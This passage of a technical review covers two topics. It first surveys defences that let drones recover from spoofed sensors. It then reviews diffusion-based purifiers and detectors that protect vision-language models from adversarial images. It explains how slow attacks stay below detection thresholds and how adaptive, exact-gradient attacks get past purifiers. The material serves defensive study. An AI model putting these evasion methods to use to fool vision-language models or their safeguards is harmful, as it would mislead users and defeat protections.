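For a quadrotor, the state $x$ has twelve numbers, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate. The input $u$ is the autopilot's target state, such as hovering at 10 metres, and $y$ is the model's output. A fitting program finds the matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ that best reproduce logs of normal flights. The model describes the control program, motors and airframe together, so it predicts how the whole drone responds to an instruction. Because its form is fixed in advance, it needs much less data than a general neural network would.

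A second step converts the predicted state into sensor readings. The gyroscope's reading is the predicted rotation rate, and GPS readings come directly from the predicted position and velocity. The accelerometer's reading comes from the change in velocity $v$ over $k$ time steps of length $\Delta t$,

$$a(t) = c_k\,\frac{v(t) - v(t-k)}{k\,\Delta t},$$

where $c_k$ is a constant. For the barometer, the standard formula for air pressure at altitude $z$ is

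$$P = P_0 \exp\!\left[-\frac{g M (z-h_0)}{R\,T_0}\right],$$

where $P_0$ and $T_0$ are the pressure and temperature at a reference height $h_0$, $g$ is gravity, $M$ the molar mass of air and $R$ the gas constant. Near the ground, one metre of altitude changes the pressure by about 12 pascals.

Once the real sensor is switched off, the prediction depends on the model, the instructions and the state at the moment of switching. That state came from the real sensors, including the one now under attack. The method is therefore closer to ModalPatch, the driving module that continues from stored frames, than to predicting LiDAR from a camera, which uses only another stream. It can't predict the effect of a gust of wind that begins after the switch, because neither the instructions nor the starting state contain information about it.

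The model also has to match the vehicle. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024), a survey, notes that methods can usually guarantee the vehicle returns to the desired state if they have a known model of it, but usually not otherwise. A fitted model includes the drone's weight, which changes when a delivery drone picks up or drops its parcel, a case Choi and colleagues don't test.

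### Corrections and a running total

Even a good model deviates from the real readings within seconds, so Choi and colleagues repeatedly correct it while no attack is detected. On the Solo, they do this in windows of 575 milliseconds, or 230 passes of the control loop.

1. A filter removes fast noise from the real reading $m$.
2. At the start of each window, the software sensor copies the real reading, and the running total of differences returns to zero.
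3. The average error of the previous window is subtracted from the new predictions. This mainly corrects for wind, which rarely changes much in half a second.
4. The program adds up the differences between the real reading and the software reading $m_s$, and switches to the software sensor when

$$r = \sum_t |m(t) - m_s(t)| > T.$$

The threshold $T$ is the largest total seen in any window of normal flight, plus a margin. A longer window causes more false alarms, and a shorter one causes more missed attacks. With the chosen settings, Choi and colleagues found no false alarms in 20 normal missions and no missed attacks in 20 attacked ones. This is a small test, since even a true false-alarm rate of 14% per mission would produce no false alarms in 20 missions about one time in twenty. How much false alarms matter also depends on how rare attacks are, as in the coin example.

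The system is meant to return to the real sensor once the differences stay small for long enough. The algorithm as printed can't do this, because the running total resets only while the real sensor is in use and can only grow after a switch. The actual code may differ, but the experiments used continuous attacks, so they don't test whether the system switches back.

When every gyroscope is under attack, the system needs extra information, so it estimates tilt from the accelerometer, which senses the direction of gravity, and heading from the magnetometer. It then combines these estimates with the software gyroscope in a weighted sum. This is the only part of the method that predicts an attacked sensor from clean ones. It assumes that the accelerometer and magnetometer are intact, which was false in the 2018 experiment. Choi and colleagues tested combined attacks on GPS, barometers and gyroscopes,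 but not on accelerometers or magnetometers.

### Ten seconds, or three

Choi and colleagues tested four simulated vehicles (two quadrotors, a six-rotor drone and a ground rover) and two real ones (the Solo and a rover). They added code to the firmware that changed the sensor readings on command, just before the autopilot used them, instead of using loudspeakers or GPS transmitters. In their 2025 slides, *Crash, Fail-safe, or Recover*, Dash and Pattabiraman explain that this approach is common because real attack hardware takes expertise to operate, and repeated crashes damage equipment and can injure people.

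Software attacks are probably harsher than real ones in one respect, because the researchers choose the exact false value. They also leave out side effects that a real signal might have on other sensors.

Choi and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if the vehicle stayed close to its expected state for a set time, for example within 3 metres for 10 seconds. In simulated light or moderate wind, the drone flew stably for at least 10 seconds after the switch. That time dropped sharply in winds above 20 miles per hour. When all the gyroscopes were under attack and the system didn't use the accelerometer and magnetometer, stable flight lasted only about 3 seconds. Using them made the flight longer and steadier, but the paper gives no exact duration.

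The real vehicles followed the same pattern. When all three gyroscopes reported false values, the Solo kept hovering with some visible wobble, whereas it crashed without the defence. With the defence, it also flew a square route through five waypoints with little deviation when its GPS position was shifted by 20 metres. The rover kept driving straight when random values replaced its GPS position.

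Choi and colleagues present this as time for an emergency landing or for a person to take over. They cite studies in which drivers took 3 to 7 seconds to resume control of a highly automated vehicle. Three seconds would be too short for many of those drivers, and a drone's operator, who may be watching several drones or none, could take longer.

### How a small error grows

Small errors in a software sensor accumulate into large ones over time, an effect known as *drift*. Drift is worst for gyroscopes because their errors pass through several stages before they affect the drone's position. An error in rotation rate adds up to an error in tilt, which makes the drone accelerate sideways. That acceleration adds up to speed, and the speed adds up to distance.

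Suppose that the software gyroscope is wrong by a constant $\omega$ = 0.5 degrees per second and that no other sensor corrects it. With $\omega$ in radians per second, the drone's sideways error after $t$ seconds is about

$$\frac{g\,\omega\,t^3}{6},$$

if we ignore air resistance.

| Time without correction | Error in tilt | Sideways speed | Distance off course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.5° | 0.04 m/s | 1 cm |
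| 3 seconds | 1.5° | 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m |
| 5 seconds | 2.5° | 1.1 m/s | 1.8 m |
| 10 seconds | 5° | 4.3 m/s | 14 m |
| 20 seconds | 10° | 17 m/s | 114 m |

Doubling the time multiplies the sideways drift by eight. The drone would stay within 3 metres for 10 seconds only if the rate error were below about 0.1 degrees per second. The drift would grow more slowly if the error changed sign, and a working GPS would let the autopilot detect and correct it.

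By contrast, replacing only the GPS is much easier. If the software sensor's speed is wrong by 0.1 metres per second, the position is off by 1 metre after 10 seconds and 2 metres after 20. This probably explains much of why Choi and colleagues could recover from GPS and barometer attacks without extra help, but needed other sensors when all the gyroscopes were under attack.

### DeLorean and the last trusted state

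The software sensors do badly when the attack lasts longer and affects more kinds of sensor. Dash and colleagues compared them with their own four-step system, DeLorean, which also uses a model of the vehicle but first tries to identify the attacked sensors.

1. An existing detector compares the predicted and measured states and raises an alarm.
2. DeLorean examines how much each part of the state changed between successive moments. If the changes exceed their normal range twice in a row, it marks the corresponding sensor as attacked.
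3. It discards the recent history and takes the last state from before the current recording window. It then moves that state forward with the model, step by step, to estimate the present values for the attacked sensors. The other sensors supply their own readings.
4. A recovery controller steers the vehicle using this mixed state.

The normal range for each change extends to the median plus three standard deviations, measured on 15 to 25 flights without attacks. Dash and colleagues describe the second step as causal analysis with a factor graph, a diagram of how probabilities depend on one another, but their formula amounts to checking whether both changes are too large. On average, this rule identified the attacked sensors in 95% of simulated cases, while three methods that compare each sensor with a prediction did so in 56% to 62.5%. In 20 flights with wind and no attack, the rule raised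 a false alarm in one (5%), against 15% to 20% for the other methods.

Returning to stored states is an older idea. In *Cyber-Physical System Checkpointing and Recovery*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2018) proposed using a system's history to estimate its state when an attacker has compromised some of its components.

Dash and colleagues ran 100 simulated missions per vehicle for each method, attacking every sensor of one to five kinds. The table gives the percentage of missions that ended within 10 metres of the destination without a crash or a stall. The method in the middle column uses the same recovery controller as DeLorean but treats all the sensors as attacked.

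| Kinds of sensor attacked | Software sensors (2020) | Trust no sensor | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 82 | 88 |
| 5 | 0 | 82 | 82 |

Dash and colleagues tested Choi and colleagues' software sensors as a competitor to their own method, and the drones crashed every time three or more kinds of sensor were under attack. This doesn't contradict Choi and colleagues' results, because they wanted the software sensors to work only long enough for an emergency landing, while Dash and colleagues required the drone to finish its mission.

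On four real vehicles, DeLorean completed every mission with up to three kinds of sensor under attack, and 80% of them with all five under attack. No vehicle crashed, and the failed missions missed the destination by 15.6 metres on average. The paper reports recovery in 93% of cases overall, again with attacks produced in software. The false values were large, such as GPS shifts of 5 to 50 metres or pressure errors equivalent to about 8 metres of altitude.

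Each attack in the tests had a range of 200 metres, so the real sensors became usable again after the drone left that area. The drone could therefore finish its mission without flying accurately during the attack. Dash and colleagues assumed a route without obstacles, where a temporary error of several metres is less dangerous. Their later system, SpecGuard, trains the recovery controller to follow safety rules such as keeping 10 metres from obstacles.

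### Trusting no sensor or some of them

The simplest response to an alarm is to ignore every sensor and steer using only the model. Engineers call this *open-loop* control because no measurements correct the result. If the system can tell which sensor is under attack, it can keep using the others and run a *partly closed loop*.

DeLorean's advantage over the open-loop method, which uses no sensor readings during recovery, comes entirely from this choice, since the two share a controller. In one test of the open-loop method on a real drone, an attack on GPS and the accelerometer during take-off made the drone climb to 18 metres instead of 10, and it later landed 15 metres from its destination. In a similar flight, DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 metres of its path during take-off. With one kind of sensor under attack, open-loop recovery lengthened simulated missions by 14.5%, while DeLorean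 lengthened them by 2.4%. The difference disappeared when all five kinds were under attack, because DeLorean then had no clean sensors to use.

A stronger open-loop method narrows the gap. Zhang, Burbano and colleagues developed it in *Fast Attack Recovery for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* because, they argued, earlier work had ignored random disturbances with no upper limit, such as an unusually strong gust. It steers the system towards a set of safe states while allowing for these disturbances. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues use it in the false-altitude example, where the drone has to return to a safe range of heights. They report that the open-loop version reached that range faster and more accurately than two older methods, one of them based on virtual sensors. Keeping the sensors that weren't attacked improved the result only slightly, though it brought the drone closer to the middle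 of the range.

The two findings probably differ because the drones had different tasks. Returning to a safe height is a short manoeuvre, so drift has little time to build up. Dash and colleagues' drones had to fly a whole route and land in the right place, with attacks lasting up to 30 seconds in the example flights. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues' short paper presents its results only as graphs, so the size of the "slight" improvement is hard to judge.

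The partly closed loop also depends on a correct diagnosis, since an attacked sensor that goes undetected would feed false readings into the recovery. In Dash and colleagues' tests on two of the real vehicles, with three kinds of sensor under attack, the diagnosis was right in only 80% of cases, but every mission still succeeded. The missed readings may have been fairly harmless.

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker controls at most $s$ of a drone's sensors, without assuming which ones. The method checks every combination of sensors left after excluding $s$ of them, and keeps each drone state that fits all the readings in that combination. Of the commands that are safe for every state it kept, it then picks the one closest to the intended command.

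Suppose that a drone must stay out of a zone that begins at 25 metres. One position sensor reads 5 metres, a second reads 20, and at most one is false. Both positions remain possible, so the drone must fly cautiously enough to be safe at 20 metres. If a third sensor also reads 5 metres, only that position fits two sensors, and the restriction disappears. Tan and colleagues' approach requires that the drone's state can still be worked out after removing any $s$ sensors. When no command is safe for every possible state, their drone receives a command to stop moving.

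### Attacks that stay below the threshold

Choi and colleagues assume that an attacker can't keep the false readings close enough to the true ones to avoid detection. They argue that sound and similar signals are hard to control precisely, and that the attacker would have to estimate the drone's internal readings every 2.5 milliseconds without access to them.

The rover test used a GPS error of about 0.00001 degrees of longitude, or roughly one metre. While the rover drove straight, the attack went undetected and gradually pushed it to the right. At a sharp turn, which the attacker was assumed not to know about, the estimate failed and the system switched to the software sensor. This stopped the drift but couldn't correct the deviation that had already built up.

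This only weakly supports the assumption, because the outcome depended on the turn. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could continue the attack to the end of a simple route, and suggest adding secret manoeuvres. However, many useful flights are simple. Dash and colleagues' set of 340 missions includes 70 that follow a straight line, with parcel delivery given as an example.

The repeated resets also limit the protection. The software sensor copies the physical sensor's reading at the start of every window, even if that reading is false. Choi and colleagues argue that adding up differences over a window restricts a slow attack, but this only limits how much the false reading can change in each window. Suppose the threshold allows a difference of 1 metre and the false position moves by half a metre per window. No window exceeds the threshold, but after a minute, or 104 windows,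 the position is 52 metres wrong. The correction for wind makes this worse, since it subtracts any steady difference from the next predictions.

*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) also reports that detectors based on prediction errors respond well to sudden jumps but can miss a slow drift for a long time. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes how slowly varying false data can stay within the detection thresholds of software whose code is public, so an attacker may not need live access to the vehicle's readings.

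Dash and colleagues found that their detector, which adds up small errors over time, caught slow attacks on all sensors at once in under 3.3 seconds, but slow attacks on GPS alone lasted 15 to 18 seconds. They therefore set DeLorean's recording window to 15 to 18.5 seconds, so that the detector would catch an attack before it could contaminate the previous window.

That works only if the attack starts near the beginning of a window. If it starts late in one window and is detected in the next, it has already altered the end of the earlier recording, which DeLorean treats as trusted. This happened in DeLorean's tests on a simulated quadrotor, which used attacks designed around the window. DeLorean detected randomly varying errors within one window, but a gradually growing error and an intermittent one reached the trusted history and moved the drone 3.28 and 2.1 metres off its path, respectively.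 DeLorean recovered in both cases because the contamination was small.

Going back further would give a cleaner starting point, but the model would have to run longer without correction, so drift would grow. It is also unclear how the diagnosis step would catch a slow attack, since it looks for large changes between successive states (several metres for position) and a slow attack produces none. Dash and colleagues don't explain how their rule identified the attacked sensors in these tests.

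The harm in those tests was only a few metres, which suggests that a good detector can limit a slow attack even if it can't prevent one, but the tests covered only three simple patterns of error. Park and Yoo cite a proof that a GPS attack can push a single vehicle arbitrarily far off course without detection. In their own simulations, false GPS positions moved by 2 to 20 centimetres per second, and ArduPilot's built-in check never responded. They also ran a purpose-built monitor offline on the filter's errors. It detected the attack in all 20 runs at each speed, with one false alarm in 10 normal runs, but detecting an attack doesn't restore the lost position.

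Park and Yoo recover the drones' positions using real clean streams instead of a motion model. Each drone in a group measures its distance to the others by radio, and some also have a position reference that doesn't use GPS, such as a camera that recognises landmarks. The system uses these measurements to rebuild every drone's position. When GPS was off by about 10.1 metres, the median error for drones without their own reference was 0.39 metres. The distances alone wouldn't be enough, because they stay the same when an attack shifts every drone's GPS position equally.

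Even then, a slow enough attack remains invisible. Suppose that the reference itself can drift at a speed $\gamma$ over a flight of length $T$. The system must accept a difference of up to $\gamma T$ without raising an alarm. An attack that starts at time $t_s$ and moves at speed $v$ in the same direction as the drift produces a difference of $v(T-t_s) - \gamma T$ by the end. The alarm therefore needs

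$$v > \frac{2\gamma}{1 - t_s/T}.$$

If the attack starts a quarter of the way through, the speed limit for staying hidden is 2.67 times the drift speed. Park and Yoo measured a limit of 2.66 times the drift speed plus 1.3 centimetres per second for noise. With a drift of 1 centimetre per second, an attacker could stay hidden at almost 4 centimetres per second, which adds up to about 12 metres in five minutes if the noise term stays the same. Errors shared by several references are more dangerous. When 10% of the references failed together, the detection rate fell from 100% to 17%.

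## Attacked images cleaned with the help of text

Defences for images usually try to clean the attacked image, whereas the drone defences discard a false reading and compute a new one. The image defences protect *vision-language models*, such as chatbots that take an image and a question and answer in text. An attacker changes the image slightly so that the model describes a cat as a dog, or picks the wrong product on a web page. The image is the untrusted stream, and the text is supposed to be clean.

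### Noise, then a denoiser

Most of these defences use *diffusion purification*, whose best-known form is DiffPure, which Nie and others published in 2022. A diffusion model normally starts from pure noise, but DiffPure starts partway through the denoising steps. It adds random noise to the attacked image and then runs the steps that remain. With $x$ for the clean image, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ for random noise, the noisy image is

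$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\,(x + \delta) + \sqrt{1-a}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $a$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises.

Suppose $a = 0.9$, pixel values run from −1 to 1, and the attacker changes every value by 8/255 of the full range, or 0.063. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the size of the perturbation, so no single pixel reveals the attack. The denoiser then rebuilds a plausible picture, and because it learned from ordinary pictures, it tends to remove the perturbation along with the noise.

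But the noise doesn't destroy the perturbation. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and the perturbation's length across all of them is about ten times the noise in that direction. Anyone who knew the perturbation could easily detect it in the noisy image. The defence therefore depends on the denoiser removing the perturbation, and an attacker can look for perturbations that it doesn't remove.

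More noise makes that harder but also damages the picture. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, using a shopping agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. The agent must choose the product the user asked for from five on a web page. The attacker didn't know about the defence and changed the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable. The noise level is a fraction of the full diffusion process.

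| Noise level | Accuracy lost on clean pages (points) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7 |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0 |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3 |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7 |

At 0.4, accuracy fell even under attack, presumably because the denoiser was repainting the products. *ADBM* (2024) reports a similar trade-off for image classifiers.

### How text steers the denoiser

Many diffusion models also accept a text $c$. By Bayes' rule, the direction in which such a model moves the noisy image is

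$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid c) = \nabla \log p(x_t) + \nabla \log p(c \mid x_t).$$

The first term points towards likely pictures and the second towards pictures that fit the text. If the noise makes it unclear whether an animal is a cat or a dog, the text can show which it is.

Suppose that what remains of an attacked image favours a cat over a dog by 3 to 1, and that the text names the right animal nine times out of ten. The word "cat" then raises the odds to 27 to 1, while the word "dog" changes them to 3 to 1 in favour of a dog. Text can therefore reverse the conclusion drawn from the image, so the source of the text matters.

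The vision-language model can caption the image itself, but if the attack makes it misclassify the image as a dog, its caption will describe a dog and steer the denoiser toward drawing one. The calculation above assumed that errors in the text are independent of the attack, which is false for this caption. Like any prediction from a single stream, the caption also adds no information to the image it came from. A different model might make better use of the image in its caption, but only if the attack doesn't fool that model too.

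A user's words are independent of the attacked pixels, but they often give little information about the picture. The question "What colour is the car?" reveals only that there is a car. In Lin and colleagues' shop, the user's request names a product but doesn't identify which of the five photos shows it. Using the request to guide the cleaning of all five could make the wrong products look more like the right one. Neither the text nor the image is clean if the user is also the attacker, as in a jailbreak, where someone tries to get forbidden output from a chatbot.

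### CoDefend and its fixed instruction

Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *CODEFEND*, present a defence that combines image cleaning with text. They started from InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a picture according to a written instruction, and fine-tuned it on pairs of attacked images and their clean originals. Training minimises

$$\big\| \epsilon - U\big(z_t,\, t,\, E(x_{\text{adv}}),\, c_T\big) \big\|^2,$$

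where $z_t$ is a compressed version of the clean image with noise $\epsilon$ added, $E(x_{\text{adv}})$ is the compressed attacked image, $c_T$ is the instruction, and $U$ is the network that predicts the noise. The network learns to produce the clean picture while looking at the attacked one.

Every picture gets the same instruction, "Remove the adversarial noise while preserving original image details". It doesn't indicate whether the picture showed a cat or a dog, so the text can't help in the way described above. The cleaning relies on the attacked image and on what the network learned from the training pairs. Unlike in DiffPure, the network also receives the attacked image without added noise at every step, so it must have learned to ignore the perturbation.

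CoDefend also uses text after cleaning the image. A language model, LLaMA-2 7B, writes a protective prefix for the user's question, and the vision-language model receives the prefix, the question and the cleaned image. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 7B on prefixes they had optimised to produce correct answers. The prefix depends on the question, which is independent of the image, but the prefix doesn't affect the cleaning.

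They tested the system on three vision-language models (BLIP, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4) with four published attacks. In one test, they trained the purifier on a mixture of all four attacks. In the harder test, they trained it only on the BARD attack and tested it on the others as well. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly under attacks the purifier had not seen in training.

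| Model and attack | No defence | DiffPure | CoDefend, cleaning only | CoDefend, cleaning and prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, VLATTACK | 50.4 | 44.5 | 58.8 | 50.4 |
| BLIP, BSA | 61.8 | 50.4 | 64.1 | 56.5 |
| BLIP, TRANSFER | 53.5 | 74.8 | 89.0 | 82.7 |
| BLIP-2, TRANSFER | 37.1 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 41.1 |
| MiniGPT-4, TRANSFER | 66.9 | 76.8 | 74.8 | 74.8 |

The fine-tuned cleaning beat DiffPure in four of the five rows. The prefix lowered accuracy by six to eight points in all three BLIP rows and helped only in the BLIP-2 row, by two points. The prefix did better in the test with familiar attacks, raising accuracy in five of seven cases. But the percentages there are consistent with test sets of only 18 to 32 images, so four of those five gains amount to a single image each.

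Zhu and colleagues stress that CoDefend cut the success rate of targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong output, from 74–100% to zero. DiffPure also cut it to zero in every case. CoDefend's advantage is clearer on clean pictures, where it lowered the quality score for captions by 4 to 6%, compared with 10 to 17% for DiffPure.

The attacks targeted the undefended models, and no test optimised an attack through the purifier. These are therefore replayed attacks, not adaptive ones.

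### Drawing the caption to check it

A caption written from an attacked image is poor guidance for cleaning, but it can help to detect the attack. In *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024), the vision-language model describes the input, an image generator draws a new picture from the description, and the system compares the two pictures. If an attack has made the model describe a cat as a dog, the generated picture shows a dog while the input still shows a cat.

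The comparison uses image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers $z$ summarising its content. The system raises an alarm when

$$\frac{z_{\text{in}} \cdot z_{\text{gen}}}{\|z_{\text{in}}\|\,\|z_{\text{gen}}\|} < \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. With ten encoders, one model's average similarity was 0.67 for clean images and 0.42 for images under a targeted attack. For MiniGPT-4, the averages were 0.58 and 0.49, which are much harder to separate.

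On an equal mixture of clean and attacked images, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the best version of MirrorCheck was right up to 99% of the time. For MiniGPT-4, however, it was right only 67% of the time, while three competing detectors reached 85%. MirrorCheck detects attacked images but doesn't replace them, since it discards the generated picture after the comparison. The full procedure took about 15 seconds per image, though using fewer generation steps cut this to 1.2 seconds with a small loss of accuracy. MirrorCheck may also miss an attack that changes one important detail, such as the number on a sign, because it compares overall content.

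An attacker who knows about MirrorCheck has to fool the model and also make the encoders produce similar outputs for the input and the generated picture. Fares and colleagues make this harder by choosing the generator and encoders at random and adding noise to the encoders' weights. When they attacked the whole system at a budget of 8/255, MirrorCheck detected the attack over 98% of the time with seven or more encoders.

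That test used only ten pairs of images and targets. An attack that works on a quarter of all images would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time. The attacker also needs a gradient, which can't pass through a caption because a caption is a sequence of separate words. Fares and colleagues approximated this step with a small trained network. The approximation may be good, but similar shortcuts made diffusion purifiers look much stronger than they are.

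### Why purifiers looked strong

Nie and others reported that a classifier protected by DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, under attacks with a budget of 8/255. Later researchers found three main problems with evaluations of this kind.

The first was approximate gradients. An adaptive attack has to compute how each pixel affects the final answer through every denoising step, which normally means keeping the whole calculation in memory. Nie and others used an approximation that needs less memory, but a less accurate gradient weakens the attack and so makes the defence look better. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) proposed a more reliable procedure, and *DiffAttack* (2023) reported much more successful attacks than earlier ones. Exact gradients are now practical to compute by storing only the intermediate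 images and recalculating each step when needed.

The second problem was that the added noise differs each time, so the same attacked image produces many different cleaned images. Attackers usually average the gradients from several of them. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *DiffHammer* that this can fail because different cleaned versions often have different weaknesses. Suppose that brightening a patch fools the classifier in half of the versions and darkening it works in the other half. The two gradients cancel and the attack makes no progress, even though either change would work half the time. Their attack looks for the largest group of versions that share a weakness and targets that group.

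The third problem was allowing the attacker only one try. An attack that works one time in ten has a $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Against DiffPure at 8/255, Wang and colleagues found that robustness over ten tries was 41.7%, not the 59.6% suggested by a single try. (Their text swaps the two labels.) Randomness also hurts the defender when there is no attack. DiffPure's accuracy on clean images was 91.0% on average but 76.6% when every repeated try had to be right. How much repeated tries matter depends on the application. Someone trying to log in as another person needs only one success, while an attack on a driver-assistance camera may get only one chance.

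In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) used exact gradients to test two versions of the purifier, one based on a continuous diffusion process and one on separate steps. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Where there are two numbers, the first uses one cleaned version of each image and the second averages the classifier's output over 50 cleaned versions.

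| Evaluation | Continuous version | Stepwise version |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's own, approximate gradients | 70.6 | – |
| DiffAttack, as first reported | 46.9 | 54.7 |
| DiffAttack, rechecked by Du and colleagues | 55.5 / 61.6 | 64.7 / 67.7 |
| Exact gradients | 45.7 / 42.8 | 40.2 / 35.3 |

DiffPure's own evaluation overstated its robustness, but DiffAttack also seems to have overstated its success. Du and colleagues warn against counting an attack as successful the first time it survives one random cleaning, because the same image may not survive the next.

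Averaging 50 cleaned versions raised the continuous version's clean accuracy from 89.0% to 93.3%, but lowered its accuracy under the exact attack by about three points. The attack was optimised against the average, so it became more reliable when averaging removed the randomness. *ADBM* had already found that a full-gradient attack left DiffPure with 41 to 46% accuracy, depending on how it generated the cleaned image, which agrees well with Du and colleagues' figures for the continuous version.

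An accuracy of 35 to 46% is well above zero, so the purifier removes some attacks even when the attacker knows about it. But Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that gradient attacks through a purifier target the diffusion model itself, not just the classifier behind it. The diffusion model can then produce an image of the wrong class instead of cleaning the attacked one.

### Purifiers in front of a shopping agent

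CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and their classifier chooses among only ten classes. Lin and colleagues ran the same kind of adaptive test on their shopping agent, using exact gradients through each diffusion purifier. The Divide-and-Conquer purifier adds more noise to the areas the model attends to and less elsewhere. The last two rows of the table are simple alternatives. Accuracy is measured on 60 attacked pages, with an attack budget of 64/255.

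| Defence | Points lost on clean pages | Attacker unaware of the defence | Attack optimised through the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, more noise elsewhere | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| Same noise level everywhere (0.2) | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Random noise without a denoiser | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |

When the attacker knew the defence, the two main purifiers each scored about 30 to 34 points lower, but they still did far better than JPEG compression, with a similar loss on clean pages. Lin and colleagues describe these scores against an adaptive attacker as upper bounds. When they continued the attack for three times as many steps on 20 pages, the purifier with a single noise level lost another 15 points, while Divide-and-Conquer lost 2.5. They didn't run this check on the version with more noise,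 so its score of 80.8 is promising but less certain. With 60 pages, each score could also be off by about ten points.

SSNI, another purifier, estimates how much noise each image needs. Its estimate was only about 1% higher on the attacked photos than on clean ones. It kept 56.7% accuracy against an attacker who didn't know about it, while a fixed noise level that lost as much accuracy on clean pages kept 75.0%. Lin and colleagues think the estimator treated the smooth, visible perturbation as ordinary picture content. Like a caption generated from the attacked image, the estimate is unreliable because the attacker influences the image it is based on.

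None of the purifiers in these adaptive tests uses text, so the tests don't show how well a text-steered purifier would do. Text from an independent source might make the attack harder, since the attacker would also have to overcome its pull towards the correct image. CoDefend's instruction is the same for every image, so it provides no such pull, and an attacker could presumably compute gradients through CoDefend as through the other purifiers. Lin and colleagues also cite PureProof, a 2026 attack designed to work on purifier-protected vision-language models without access to the target model's internals.

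### Keeping part of the image or none of it

All of these purifiers keep part of the attacked image. Lin and colleagues found that a median of 62% of a smooth perturbation's energy (the sum of its squared pixel changes) survived a purifier that used a noise level of 0.4 everywhere. A median of 91% survived Divide-and-Conquer, although the agent still chose correctly on 87.5% of attacked pages. Divide-and-Conquer seems to have stopped the perturbation from working without removing most of it, which may help explain why an attacker who knows the purifier can make the perturbation work again.

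Cleaning is also useful because it keeps the image, whose details the model often needs. If cleaning destroys those details, it can cause errors almost as harmful as an attack's, such as an agent misreading a price. When Lin and colleagues shrank pictures to 256 by 256 pixels before cleaning, as the original version of Divide-and-Conquer does, accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell by 35.7 points. With full-size pictures, it fell by 4.0 points.

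Full replacement would discard the image and generate a new one from text. This would block some attacks and make others possible, depending on where the text comes from.

| What the model receives | What it keeps of the attacked image | Main route left to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked image after noise and denoising | most of the content and some of the perturbation | a perturbation optimised through the purifier |
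| Picture generated from the model's own caption | only what the caption says | an image that produces a false caption |
| Picture generated from the user's words | nothing | the words themselves, or the generator's training data |

The last row is the text-only baseline from the meme and X-ray tests, plus a slow image generator. If the user asks what a sign says, the generator will produce a made-up sign.

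In the middle row, a caption of a few dozen words can't carry a pattern of tiny pixel changes, so perturbations that depend on exact pixel values would be lost. But a false caption would still reach the generator, which would then draw a convincing dog with no perturbation in it. A check like MirrorCheck, run on the new picture, would detect no mismatch between the picture and its description.

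## Attacks aimed at the stream used for prediction

An image generated from a false caption no longer contains the attacker's perturbation, but it still shows what the attacker wanted. The same thing can happen whenever a system predicts one input from another. Once a car replaces its LiDAR data with a prediction from the camera, further changes to the LiDAR have no effect, so an attacker would target the camera instead.

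### One change, two paths

Take a fusion model that computes a single score from a camera value $x_1$ and a LiDAR value $x_2$:

$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2.$$

When a reconstructor $g$ supplies the second input, a change $\delta$ in the camera value moves the score by

$$\Delta s = w_1\,\delta + w_2\,\big[g(x_1+\delta) - g(x_1)\big].$$

The first term is the direct path and the second is the path through the reconstructor. Suppose the camera and LiDAR inputs are both estimates of the distance to the car ahead, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and the reconstructor copies the camera's estimate. An attack that adds 10 metres to the camera's estimate moves the output by 2 metres while the LiDAR works, and by 10 metres after the reconstruction replaces it. A check that compares the two inputs would find a 10-metre gap with the real LiDAR but none after the replacement, because both inputs then contain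 the same error.

An early version of *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng et al.) shows how an image attack directly affects the fused features in a small network. Changing one image feature changes every fused feature in proportion to the weight connecting them, while the LiDAR features stay the same. If the LiDAR is reconstructed from the attacked image, its features change too. The fusion model was also trained on real LiDAR measurements, so it weights the reconstruction as heavily as a real measurement.

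The double path might seem to make replacement worse than using the camera alone, but in a purely linear system it doesn't. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights with the smallest squared error on the two real streams, and $g(x_1) = a x_1$ is the best linear prediction of $x_2$, then the score after replacement is

$$s = (w_1 + a\,w_2)\,x_1,$$

and $w_1 + a w_2$ is exactly the weight that a model trained only on $x_1$ would learn. Both systems are equally exposed to the attacker.

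Real reconstructors are deep networks, which can respond sharply to changes that ordinary images never contain. Suppose $g$ follows ordinary changes in the camera value one for one, but its output can change 20 times as fast in some unusual direction. With the weights above, a change of 0.1 could then move the score by 1.62 instead of 0.1. A camera-only detector is also a deep network with weak points, so the system with the reconstructor isn't always more vulnerable, but it gives the attacker a second network to search. A fair test would attack both systems through the camera with the same budget.

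### Forcing the replacement

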